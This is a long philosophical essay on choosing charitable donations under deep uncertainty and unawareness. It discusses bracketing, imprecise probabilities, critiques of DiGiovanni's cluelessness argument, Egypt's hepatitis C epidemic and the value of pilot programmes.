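Many people would look at the table and say that the donor should compare 10 with 1. Bracketing is an attempt to turn this reaction into a rule. It bases the decision on the effects whose balance can be judged and sets the others aside. Kollin and colleagues work out two versions.

Bottom-up bracketing considers the beneficiaries one at a time. It sets aside anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, meaning that one option has the higher expected value on some probability functions and the other option on others, and adds up the values for everyone else. The malaria charity is clearly better for the first child and the wish charity for the second. If the comparison for future generations is unclear, only the two children remain, and the malaria charity wins by 10 to 1.

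With the numbers as published, however, the comparison for future generations is clear. The malaria charity never makes resources less likely to run out than the wish charity does, so future generations do equally well under it if p is 0.3 and worse if p is higher. By the paper's own definition, the wish charity is therefore better for them. Bracketing then sets no one aside, and because the total is as unclear as before, it picks neither charity. The intended result requires a slightly wider range. If p could be as low as 0.2, because saving children might also help to conserve resources, bracketing picks the malaria charity and the other two rules give the same answers as before. Kollin and colleagues say that their particular numbers are largely unimportant, and the idea survives this correction. But the example also shows that bracketing can ignore a large possible harm to future generations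 only if the same action might also help them.

The second example reveals a problem with the bottom-up version. A choice between two plans affects three people, and the probability of a wet year could be anything from 0% to 100%.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| Plan Y | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

Plan X is better for the first person by 1. For the second person, X is better if a wet year is very likely and Y is better otherwise. For the third, X is better if a dry year is very likely. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets aside the second and third people and chooses X, although Y produces a total of 20 and X produces 11 whatever the weather.

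Top-down bracketing avoids this by comparing the options for groups of beneficiaries. It uses every group for which the comparison is clear but would become unclear if anyone else were added. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. In the weather example, the comparison is clear for all three people together, so they are the only such group and the rule selects Y. In the corrected charity example, the largest clear group is the two children, and the rule selects the malaria charity. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version because it never contradicts expected value when every function in the set agrees.

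Under either version, the donor should usually fund the clinician rather than, say, research on cooling the planet, because her beliefs about the next few years are much firmer than her beliefs about the next few centuries. Kollin and colleagues accept that conclusion, and think people who give priority to the distant future have underestimated how unclear the effects of actions on it are.

### Rankings that go in a circle

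Both versions of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Another of the paper's examples involves two people, and the probability of a wet year is again anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for the second person, so under bracketing only the first person counts, and A ranks above B. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for the second person in both kinds of year, so both people count in that comparison. The second person gains more than the first loses, so C ranks above A.

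Each of the three options is beaten by another, so if the donor has to choose one of them, she cannot pick an unbeaten option. Kollin and colleagues suggest a weaker test, which rules out an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. All three options pass this test, but a fourth option that was slightly worse than A for everyone would fail.

Bracketing causes more trouble when offers come in a series. Suppose the donor has A and can swap it for A-minus, which is slightly worse for everyone. If she declines, she can swap A for B, and if she declines that too, she can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, she expects to take C at the last step, because it beats A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first step a choice between A-minus and B, and she takes A-minus because it ranks higher under bracketing. She ends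 up with a worse version of what she had, although she could have kept A by declining every offer. Philosophers call such a sequence a value pump, or a money pump when the loss is in cash.

Kollin and colleagues answer that the donor should first discard any plan that is worse than another workable plan on every probability function, and only then use bracketing. Taking A-minus is worse than waiting for C on every function, so she discards it. She also discards keeping A to the end. The remaining plans lead to B or to C, and bracketing ranks B above C. This avoids the pump, but the donor ends up with B even though bracketing ranks A-minus above B when the two are compared directly. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge this. They are also not confident that theirs is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices, because it might fail to recommend gathering information that would clarify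 an unclear effect.

### Three prize essays

Kollin's co-author Anthony DiGiovanni has gone further and argued that, because there are many possible outcomes we have not conceived of, we are never justified in preferring one action to another for its total consequences. The EA Forum, an online discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, held an essay competition for replies and published a selection in August during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and two others won $1,500 each.

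The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, so the entrants were trying to persuade the people whose views they criticised. The judges could have awarded up to $50,000 more to an outstanding entry, but they awarded none of this extra money because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

### Options that are never best

Thornley's essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, starts from a weakness in maximality that Mogensen had noted. The rule can permit an option that is not the best on any probability function in the set.

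For example, suppose the donor has two alternatives to the clinician, and we ignore indirect effects. A new drug would avert 12 deaths if the local parasites resist the old drug, and none if they don't. More of the old drug would avert 12 deaths if the parasites don't resist it, and none if they do. The probability of resistance is between 20% and 80%.

| | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|
| Clinician | 5 |
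| New drug | 2.4 to 9.6 |
| Old drug | 9.6 to 2.4 |
| Toss a fair coin between the drugs | 6 |

On every probability function, at least one of the drugs averts an expected six deaths or more, so funding the clinician is never the best choice. Maximality still permits it, because neither drug does better than the clinician on every function. But tossing a coin to choose between the drugs does better than the clinician on every function, because it averts an expected six deaths however likely resistance is.

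If an option is not best on any probability function in the range, then under standard assumptions some lottery, such as a coin toss between other options, beats it. Thornley concludes that a donor can be justified in preferring some actions to others even if her probabilities are very imprecise. He recommends avoiding options that are never best and choosing one that is the single best on at least one probability function.

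Clifton calls this a neat argument but has three doubts. Being best on one probability function is very thin support for an option, because the same option may be terrible on another, and he would not let it override other moral considerations. He also questions whether a rational person must prefer the coin toss. Once the coin selects the new drug, the donor must choose between the drug, which averts 2.4 to 9.6 deaths, and an option that averts five, and she no longer has any reason to prefer the drug. In this example she could avoid the difficulty by splitting her money instead of tossing a coin. If half the money does half the good, she averts six deaths for certain.

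His remaining doubt is whether anyone can tell which real options are never best. Thornley had proposed testing an action by comparing it with slight variations. Someone who gives $5 to the wish charity could also have given $4.99 or $5.01, and reflection is unlikely to show that $5 is better than both. But $5 might be exactly as good as both, in which case it could still be among the best options. Thornley has accepted this objection. The donor then has to ask directly whether an action could be the best of all those available, which is much harder to answer. In the published charity example, the rule does not narrow the choice, because the malaria charity is best if p is below 0.36 and the wish charity is best if p is above it.

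### Degrees of justification

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, criticizes the maximality rule because a single probability function that counts against an action is enough to stop the rule from requiring it. Suppose an action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of torture for a group of people. Maximality permits doing nothing. If trivial new evidence then changes the worst case from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing one, the rule requires the action, although the reasons for it have hardly changed.

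Vinding would rather say that one option can be better than another to some degree. He offers a formula as an example, without claiming that it is the best one:

degree to which A is better than B = (midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

If one option is better on every function, he counts it as fully better and does not use the formula. In the published charity example, the malaria charity's range of −60 to 15 has a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5. The wish charity has the single value 6. The result is (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, which is fairly strong support for the wish charity.

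For the clinician, the expected value of funding lies between −35 and 45, so the formula gives 5 ÷ 40, or 0.125 in favour of funding. The midpoint is 5, the number of deaths averted, because the indirect effects in that example range equally far in both directions. As that range widens, the support for funding falls towards zero but never reaches it. This fits the common feeling that uncertainty about the distant future should weaken the case for saving lives without destroying it.

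The answer depends heavily on where the range ends. If the highest probability that resources run out were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the malaria charity's expected value would run from 0 to 15 and the formula would give 0.2 in its favour. The result changes sign when the highest probability is 0.42. DiGiovanni and Clifton both worry about this because they think the ends of our real ranges are so vague that we often could not say which option the formula supports. Vinding replies that the vagueness matters only when the result is close to zero, and that this happens in far fewer cases than maximality leaves undecided. That is true if the ends are slightly vague, but it does not help a donor who cannot choose between 0.4 and 0.8.

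Clifton also objects that something the choice does not affect can change the formula's answer. In one example, an event that will happen whatever the donor does has a different expected value under each of three probability functions.

| | Expected values on the three functions | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| The unaffected event | 0, 4, 0 | |
| A plus the event | 4, 4, 0 | 2 |
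| B plus the event | 1, 5, 1 | 3 |

The formula ranks A above B when the donor leaves the event out, but B above A when she includes it. Vinding suggests this may be reasonable if what matters is the range of total outcomes rather than the difference between the options. But it is a serious problem for the donor, who could compare two actions only because everything they leave unchanged cancels out. With this formula it no longer does, so she would need to know about distant planets.

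Mogensen found the objections to maximality important but was unsure how to understand the alternative, because whether A is better than B looks like a question with a yes or no answer. Vinding advises backing the best-supported options in proportion to their support, and in particular funding research that would improve the estimates.

### The case for bottom-up bracketing

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), the third winner, defends the version that Kollin and colleagues rejected. In the weather example, the first person is better off under plan X and could complain if the donor chose Y. Given the donor's probabilities, the other two have no complaint against either plan. If the reasons to help people come from the people themselves, the donor should choose X even though Y has the higher total, because only the first person has a complaint.

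The essay supports this with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An endless line of people has exactly one person at each whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. Everyone's welfare then rises by 100. There is still exactly one person at every level, so the overall pattern is unchanged, yet every person is much better off. The example shows that it can matter who gets what, but it does not show that plan X is better, because nobody in Kagan's case loses anything.

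Mogensen's reply on the weather example is more damaging. In it, "Twiggy" refers to whichever person would get 20 under plan Y. Under plan X, Twiggy gets nothing, whatever the weather, and so has a much larger complaint against X than the first person has against Y. Anyone who rejects this reply has to explain why "the second person" properly picks out an individual and "Twiggy" does not.

Saving lives also changes who is born. Clifton considers Alice, who will have a happy life if the donor funds the clinician and will never exist otherwise. If not existing counts as zero welfare, Alice is better off if the donor gives. Other happy people will exist only if the donor keeps the money, so they are better off if the donor doesn't give. None of these people can be left out of the calculation, and the donor is as uncertain about the total as she was at the start.

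*Impartial Partially* rejects the idea that someone who never exists has a level of welfare, but holds that the terrible suffering in a future life would still be a reason not to cause that life. If funding the clinician would certainly save a child but might create such a life, the donor has a reason on each side and no clear way to weigh them. The paper accepts that either choice is then permissible.

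DiGiovanni says the essay made him more favourable to the bottom-up version. He still doubts that any well-motivated form of bracketing would guide real choices, because a gift to the malaria charity is good for some people in the far future and bad for others. The charity example leaves this out because it treats all future generations as one beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of people, which avoids the question of who exists. But nobody gives to charity for the sake of a region of space, so it is hard to see why regions should determine which effects count.

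### The case for a single probability

The donor would not need any of these rules if she assigned a single probability to each possible outcome. Her options would then always be comparable. Supporters of precise credences argue that people whose options are not comparable can be led into obvious losses.

Suppose the donor has pledged $30,000 to the malaria charity. She can move the pledge to the wish charity for free, and can later move it back for a fee of $100. The maximality rule permits the first move. It also permits the second, because a $100 fee is too small to settle a comparison that depends on the distant future. If she makes both moves, the malaria charity gets $29,900 instead of $30,000, and only the recipient of the fee gains.

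Adam Elga imagines someone being offered two bets on the same unknown claim, one straight after the other. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If q is the probability that the claim is true, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25q dollars and the second has an expected value of 25q − 10 dollars. Someone whose range for q extends below 40% and above 60% may turn down each of them, and so pass up a guaranteed $5.

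Kollin and colleagues' rule about plans deals with both cases. Moving the pledge and moving it back is worse than leaving it alone on every function, so the donor should never adopt that plan. Turning down both bets is also worse than taking both. The reply works, but it makes later choices depend on earlier ones. A donor who has turned down the first bet must take the second, which she could have refused if it were the only one offered. A donor who has moved her pledge to the wish charity must leave it there, even though she would see nothing wrong with paying the $100 if she had started there. With a single probability, she could ignore her earlier choices and still avoid the loss.

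Imprecise probabilities also conflict with deference principles, which say that you should adopt now the opinion you know you will hold once you have learned more. Roger White's coin puzzle shows the conflict. Suppose the donor's friend knows whether a larger population is good. She covers both sides of a fair coin and writes the true answer, "good" or "bad", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and the donor sees the word "good".

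The coin has landed heads if, and only if, a larger population is good, so the donor's credence in heads must now match her credence in that claim. It would be absurd for a coin toss to fix her credence about population at exactly 50%, so her credence in heads changes from 50% to a range of 30% to 70%. The same would have happened if the coin had shown "bad". She therefore knows before she looks that she will lose her precise credence in heads, whichever word she sees.

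Before she looks, she should accept a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, because its expected value is $1. After she looks, its expected value ranges from −$3.40 to $5.40, and under maximality she may refuse it. She therefore has a reason not to look at the coin if she wants to be sure of taking a good bet.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that each function in the set satisfies the principle, and only the set as a whole violates it. For example, a function that gives "good" a probability of 60% gives heads a probability of 60% if that word shows and 40% if the other does, which average to 50%. This reply explains how the problem arises, but the donor chooses with the whole set, so she still has her reason not to look.

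These problems are real, although they arise in cases whose bets and fees were designed to expose them. A donor with a single credence avoids them all. But she has to choose that credence, and in the charity example she would give to the malaria charity at 35% and to the wish charity at 37%.

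## Harms of a kind nobody has thought of

In the 1950s Egypt's health ministry began mass treatment for schistosomiasis, which people catch from parasitic worms in still water and which can badly damage the liver. Teams tested people village by village. The drug, tartar emetic, had to be injected into a vein, and Salon (2000) reports that a cure took up to 16 injections over three months. Health workers gave 36 million injections in 18 years, to an average of 250,000 patients a year (Elgharably, Gomaa and colleagues, 2016, *Hepatitis C in Egypt*). WHO advised and supported the campaigns.

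The teams reused their equipment, and *Prevalence and Modes of Transmission of Hepatitis C Virus Infection* notes that they often boiled it for less than two minutes. Some of the syringes carried hepatitis C, a virus that spreads through blood. About 80% of the people who catch it have no symptoms at first, and serious liver disease can take 20 to 40 years to appear. By the time scientists identified the virus in 1989, it had spread through much of the country, and an oral drug had replaced the injections. *Hepatitis C Elimination in Egypt* estimates that about six million Egyptians had chronic infections around 2010, and attributes 7.6% of the country's deaths to the virus.

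Frank, Mohamed and colleagues (2000), in *The role of parenteral antischistosomal therapy in the spread of hepatitis C*, connected the epidemic to the campaigns. They used ministry records to estimate how heavily each age group in four regions had been exposed to the injections, and compared this with infection rates among 8,499 people aged 10 to 50. Age groups with more exposure had higher infection rates. Rates were lower among children and young adults, and in each region the drop matched the time when the oral drug had replaced the injections. Because the regions switched at different times, a single nationwide change could not easily explain the pattern.

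The injections may have directly caused only a small part of the epidemic. Ayoub, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the historical role of parenteral antischistosomal therapy*, estimate that 8.3 million people received them, although *Hepatitis C virus infection and risk factors among patients and health-care workers* gives three to five million. In their model, the injections directly infected about 964,000 people, roughly one in nine of those treated. That is 6% of the 16.4 million infections in Egypt between 1950 and 2018, though it excludes people who later caught the virus from a campaign patient. Even at the peak in 1965, the injections directly caused only about a fifth of new infections. Ayoub and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a rapid expansion of health care with poor infection control. *Female Genital Cutting and Hepatitis C Spread in Egypt* adds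 that other countries ran similar injection campaigns without such an epidemic.

The campaigns' planners could not have listed hepatitis C as a risk, but they could have listed something close to it. The World Health Organization's *Expert Committee on Hepatitis First Report* (1953) has a section on the safety of medical procedures that pierce the skin. The Infected Blood Inquiry, a British public inquiry, records that the committee called serum hepatitis, which spreads through blood, a serious problem and suggested five preventive measures. Science News' *Treating one disease caused another* reports, though, that the teams disinfected their needles by methods then considered sufficient. The planners had reason to fear that needles would spread some infection, but much less reason to expect one that would stay hidden for a generation.

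### Unawareness and low probability

Suppose a planner had thought each injection carried a one-in-a-million chance of spreading a dangerous disease. With 36 million injections, she would have expected 36 infections. That estimate would have been far too low, but she could have corrected it with better evidence. She could not do the same for an outcome nobody had thought of, because her calculation would contain no estimate of it. Leaving an outcome out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, even though nobody has judged it impossible.

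Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility if she could include it in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. On this definition, a person can be unaware of a familiar risk that doesn't come to mind, as well as a risk for which no concept exists yet. People can also be unaware of benefits. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, its leaders did not consider what burning coal would do to the climate, so they missed one of the best reasons for building it.

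The donor's other methods give limited protection. The rule of three works only for a harm that someone has looked for, and a count of all deaths misses those that happen after the count ends. A two-year trial of the Egyptian injections would have missed nearly all the deaths from hepatitis C. Replacing a single probability with a range does not help if nobody has listed the outcome.

### Adding "something else" to the list

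One remedy is a catch-all, an extra outcome that stands for everything the donor has left out. Let c be the probability that funding the clinician has an important consequence nobody has thought of, and v its average value in lives. Let k and w be the same quantities for keeping the money. Then

difference in expected value = 5 + (c × v) − (k × w)

If the two products are equal, they cancel and the answer is still five. Otherwise the donor needs figures for them. She has to guess both the probability and the value of the catch-all, whereas with a rare side effect she at least knows that the bad outcome is a death.

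Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a complete catch-all makes sense. To understand "every other way the world might be", the donor would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those she cannot describe. They accept a more modest catch-all that covers whatever she suspects she has overlooked. This is probably enough for her purposes, but its value is no easier to set.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) explains why new discoveries do not settle the value either. Suppose the donor learns of an unexpected way in which clinics do harm. This might be a sign that more such harms remain undiscovered, or people might now have found the worst of them. To update her beliefs properly, she would need to know how likely she was to hear of this harm under each account of what remains undiscovered.

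The possibilities that occur to people are also a biased sample. Someone eager to act may think of more benefits, and someone afraid of blame may think of more dangers. What they think of also depends on what they happen to have read and whom they know. The donor can't correct for this bias because she doesn't know its direction or size.

### When a new possibility appears

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for revising probabilities after someone has thought of a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed it in 2013. If A and B are two old possibilities that cannot both be true, their ratio should stay the same:

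P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ is the probability after it. Suppose the clinician is considering three possible causes of a child's fever. She then hears of a new virus and gives it a 10% probability of being the cause.

| Cause of the fever | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 60% | 54% |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 27% |
| Another known infection | 10% | 9% |
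| New virus | not considered | 10% |

Each old probability shrinks by a tenth, so malaria is still twice as likely as pneumonia. That seems reasonable if the new virus has no bearing on which of the old causes is more likely.

Steele and Stefánsson show that a new possibility often does change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship. Steele and Stefánsson also cite the special theory of relativity, which physicists had not considered before Einstein. It changed their relative confidence in old claims about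 whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

The rule can fail even when the new idea only divides an old possibility more finely. Suppose you are going to a cinema that will show a French or German film, either a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the difficulty of the language also matters. You know the owner has simple tastes, so you expect simple language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did, although you have not thought of any new genre.

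A defender can divide the change into two steps. You first add the new possibility and keep the old ratios, then revise the ratios in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step is unjustified, since you have received no further evidence about your partner. Their objection is convincing, though they allow that the rule may hold in the narrower settings its supporters had in mind. In any case, the donor cannot apply the rule until someone has thought of the new possibility, and she has to decide about the $30,000 before then.

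### Actions that hold more surprises

People can sometimes tell that a surprise is likely without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a plan to cool the planet by managing sunlight. Even the plan's supporters admit they cannot fully predict its global effects. Replacing a village's worn-out bed nets with identical ones seems much less likely to produce a surprise.

An earlier model by Karni and Vierø gave every unknown consequence the same value, whichever action produced it. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, lets the value differ between actions and circumstances. Simplified, the value of an action is

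(known outcomes, weighted by probability) + (probability of an unknown outcome × its value for this action)

In her example, two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions. Someone prefers the first to no vaccine, but prefers no vaccine to the second. These preferences are consistent if the person expects any surprise from the first to be pleasant and any surprise from the second to be unpleasant, but they will seem contradictory to an observer who records both simply as "vaccine". One pleasant surprise led to Viagra, when the developers of sildenafil noticed an unexpected side effect while testing it for another condition.

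Suppose the clinician could avert five deaths with a familiar drug or six with a new one. The donor puts the chance of an unforeseen harm at 1% for the familiar drug and 10% for the new one, and guesses that such a harm would kill 20 people on average. The familiar drug would save an expected 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 lives on net, and the new one 6 − 2 = 4. If she guessed ten deaths instead of 20, the figures would be 4.9 and 5, and the new drug would be slightly better.

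The model shows that she can be more wary of the new drug without being inconsistent, but it doesn't test whether her wariness is reasonable. Vierø proves that choices satisfying certain conditions fit this kind of formula, and the same formula would fit the choices of someone who distrusts the second vaccine because of a baseless rumour.

### How often new kinds of harm turn up

A record of past harms can help with the probability of a surprise. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's:

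chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of cases

Suppose clinics like the donor's have recorded 40 harms, and four of those harms are of a kind seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that about 4 ÷ 40, or 10%, of future harms will be of a new kind. Any of those four would have been new if it had come last, and the other 36 would not. If the order of the records makes no difference, each of the 40 was equally likely to come last, so the last harm had a 10% chance of being new. The next harm has nearly the same chance.

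The 10% applies to harms, not to clinics. If the 40 harms came from 400 clinics observed for a year each, a clinic can expect 0.1 recorded harms a year and 0.01 of a new kind. An unforeseen harm would then have to kill 500 people on average to cancel the five deaths the clinician averts. The estimate cannot rule that out, because it does not measure severity. The next new harm could be an epidemic even if all four one-off harms were rashes.

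The estimate is also rough when the record is short. Two one-off harms instead of four would give 5%, and seven would give 17.5%. The estimate also depends on how the donor sorts the cases. If the four were reactions to different drugs and she filed them all under "drug reaction", no kind would appear only once and the estimate would fall to zero. And the record includes only harms that somebody noticed. Before 1989 it could not have included any case identified as hepatitis C, however many patients the injections had infected.

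### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni's June 2026 summary sets out his case against ranking actions by their total consequences in three premises, which are roughly as follows:

1. To justify preferring A to B for its total consequences, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect the ideal figure for A to be higher than, lower than or equal to the figure for B.
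3. Our understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse, at least because of unawareness.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences, meaning its effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times. This does not rule out other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion. A donor who wants to help these particular patients can accept the whole argument and still send the money.

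Critics of the first premise, including Chappell and Mogensen, argue that some actions are obviously better than others for the world as a whole, so a philosophical argument that implies otherwise must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has the better total consequences. A belief about the total depends on beliefs about the parts, which are too many and too complicated for an intuition about their sum to be reliable. This reply is strong for effects over thousands of years. It is also compatible with most of what people find obvious about the donor's case, which is that she has good reason to save the five patients.

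The second premise depends on how we represent a coarse understanding. DiGiovanni would have the donor divide each vague possibility into more specific ones, consider every weighting of these that her evidence allows, and prefer an option only if it does better under all of them. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the clinic will have a large consequence nobody has imagined, as good as saving 200 lives or as bad as losing them. If she gives the good version a weight of 80%, the expected value of funding is 5 + 0.05 × (160 − 40) = 11. If she gives it 20%, the expected value is −1. Funding is better on one weighting and worse on the other, so DiGiovanni would call the options incomparable. If she used 150 lives instead of 200, the range would be 0.5 to 9.5 and she would prefer funding, but she has no good reason to choose either number.

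Greaves and MacAskill object that lacking information about what might happen is nothing new, and that people can make trade-offs under unawareness as they do under ordinary uncertainty. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off. Lewis raises a harder objection for DiGiovanni, who must explain why best guesses that are only slightly better than chance would not be worth following, as Lewis thinks they are. If the donor's guesses about which action is better are right 51% of the time, and her mistakes are no larger than her successes, she does better by following them than by ignoring them.

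DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence of even this much accuracy about total consequences. Success in forecasting events a year or two ahead counts somewhat in favour of our guesses, but the biases in which possibilities occur to us count against them, and he sees no clear way to weigh the two against each other. This is a fair answer to the claim that a forecasting record shows that our guesses are this accurate. It doesn't show that the guesses are no better than chance, and someone who already accepts precise credences will estimate how reliable the guesses are.

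MacAskill and Nate Soares argue against the third premise that consequences we are unaware of should cancel out in expectation, because we do not know their direction. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction is different from having reason to think the two sides exactly balanced. Discovering a new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so that they no longer cancel out. A reader, Robi Rahman, commented that this would be good news, since we could correct our estimates in the direction the discovery indicates. DiGiovanni answered that discoveries point in several directions at once, and that the overall correction is unclear.

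DiGiovanni's own example is research on keeping AI systems under human control. He supposes that such work might lower the chance that AI systems take over by two percentage points, or raise it by one if it made companies complacent. He says he invented these figures, because his point is that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. The example illustrates the third premise well but is weak evidence for it, because the premise covers every pair of actions open to anyone. When a reader asked in July 2026 whether people are always in this position, DiGiovanni answered that we currently probably are, for any two actions, but that much more evidence and better models might change this for some.

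It matters which premise a critic rejects. If she rejects the first because she thinks bracketing is a good enough reason to act, she will probably favour near-term causes such as the clinician's. If she accepts the first but trusts best guesses about total consequences, she has to consider as many of the remote and strange possibilities as she can, as well as the five averted deaths.

### When judgement deserves trust

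Another critic, Ngo, points out that everyday decisions also involve vague models and unimagined possibilities, yet we do not think ourselves clueless about them. DiGiovanni agrees about everyday decisions, but says judgement becomes unreliable when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks we can trust judgement about effects on a given scale if we have a deep understanding of the mechanisms that produce them and evidence of consistent success in similar cases.

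Egypt's planners might have thought they met both conditions. Doctors had known since 1918 that tartar emetic could cure schistosomiasis, and health authorities had used needles against the disease since the 1920s. But the planners understood how the drug killed worms, not everything an injection could do. Their record of success was one of cured infections, which would have looked the same whether or not the syringes carried a virus. Even the later liver disease did not clearly show that they were wrong, because schistosomiasis was already a leading cause of liver disease in Egypt.

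*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes how a mistaken belief can survive in this way. It retells the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it, some escaped, and the governor learned from the rise in their numbers that his plan was wrong. The paper also describes an invented tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because its members think the sun would not otherwise rise. They never skip a day, so they never observe anything that conflicts with their belief. A record of success is therefore good evidence for a belief only if people would have observed something different had the belief been false.

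The clinician does fairly well by this stricter standard if the donor considers only the next few years. Researchers understand how malaria kills and how the drugs work. They have also compared deaths from all causes in places with and without similar programmes, and a common harm that killed quickly would have shown up in those comparisons. But delayed anaemia went unnoticed for years, one of the Ugandan programmes did not clearly reduce deaths, and another drew health workers away from government posts. The donor can learn from these failures where to be careful, but they don't make it an arbitrary guess whether the clinician does more good than harm.

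A slow, hidden harm like hepatitis C is the main exception, because the clinician will also give injections. If these carried an unknown virus and infected patients as often as the Egyptian campaigns did, about six of the 50 severely ill patients who would otherwise have lacked good care would catch it. Many of the six would live for decades, so the five averted deaths would probably outweigh the harm to these patients. But the total harm could outweigh the averted deaths if the six passed the virus on to many other people.

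The clinician fails both conditions when all effects over all time are counted. Nobody understands how five more survivors in one district will affect population, politics and technology centuries from now, and nobody has followed the effects of a past clinic for that long. DiGiovanni adds that people who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, which is close to the opposite of a record of success. The donor's evidence supports a judgement that the clinician will save lives in the district over the next few years, but it does not support the same confidence that the donation will make the whole of history better.

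## Acting in steps and watching for harm

A donor who cannot foresee how a clinic might do harm can still limit any harm it does. She can pay for a small version first, track deaths from all causes, and expand the clinic only if the results are good.

### What a pilot is worth

The value of information is the expected value of deciding with the information minus the expected value of deciding without it. For a donor with a single credence, free information never has negative value, because she can always ignore it. If no result would change her decision, the information has zero value.

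Suppose, again with invented figures, that a programme has a 90% chance of averting five deaths and a 10% chance of causing 50. Its expected value is (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 50) = −0.5, so she should not fund it. If a pilot would reveal which outcome to expect, she could fund the programme only if it would avert deaths, and her expected value would be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The information is therefore worth 4.5 deaths averted. If the pilot's expense and the delay for patients are together as bad as one death, running it is still worth 3.5 deaths averted.

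Real pilots can miss things. Let s be the chance that the pilot detects the harm if there is one. The expected value of running the pilot, and going ahead if it finds nothing, is

(0.9 × 5) − 0.1 × (1 − s) × 50 − 1 = 5s − 1.5

| Chance that the pilot detects the harm | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0 |

If the pilot would detect fewer than 30% of harms, she does better to drop the idea. False alarms also lower the expected value, from 2.5 to 1.6 if a pilot that detects 80% of harms leads her to reject one good programme in five.

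The chance that a pilot detects harm depends partly on its size. Fifty deaths among the clinician's 2,000 patients would be one in 40. At that rate, a pilot with 20 patients has a 40% chance of including at least one such death, and one with 120 has a 95% chance, consistent with the rule of three for unseen harms. Because some malaria patients die anyway, a real pilot would need more than 120 patients and a comparison group.

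### Warning signs in a vaccine trial

One example is RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine that WHO recommended. Its main trial ran from 2009 to 2014 in seven African countries and enrolled 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months and 6,537 younger infants. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive four doses, three doses or a vaccine against a different disease. The vaccine cut malaria cases in the older group by about 36% over four years.

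*Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* (Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues, 2019) reports three worrying safety differences in the older group.

| | Four doses | Three doses | Control vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2,976 | 2,972 | 2,974 |
| Meningitis cases | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Cerebral malaria cases | 19 | 24 | 10 |
| Girls who died | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
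| Boys who died | 1.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, the control group would have at most one of the 22 cases about once in 600 trials. But the researchers compared many outcomes in two age groups, and comparing that many will produce some striking differences by luck. The meningitis cases did not cluster after the doses, they had several different causes, and the younger infants showed no excess. Guerra Mendoza and colleagues, several of whom worked for the vaccine's manufacturer, GSK, thought the meningitis and cerebral malaria findings were probably due to chance.

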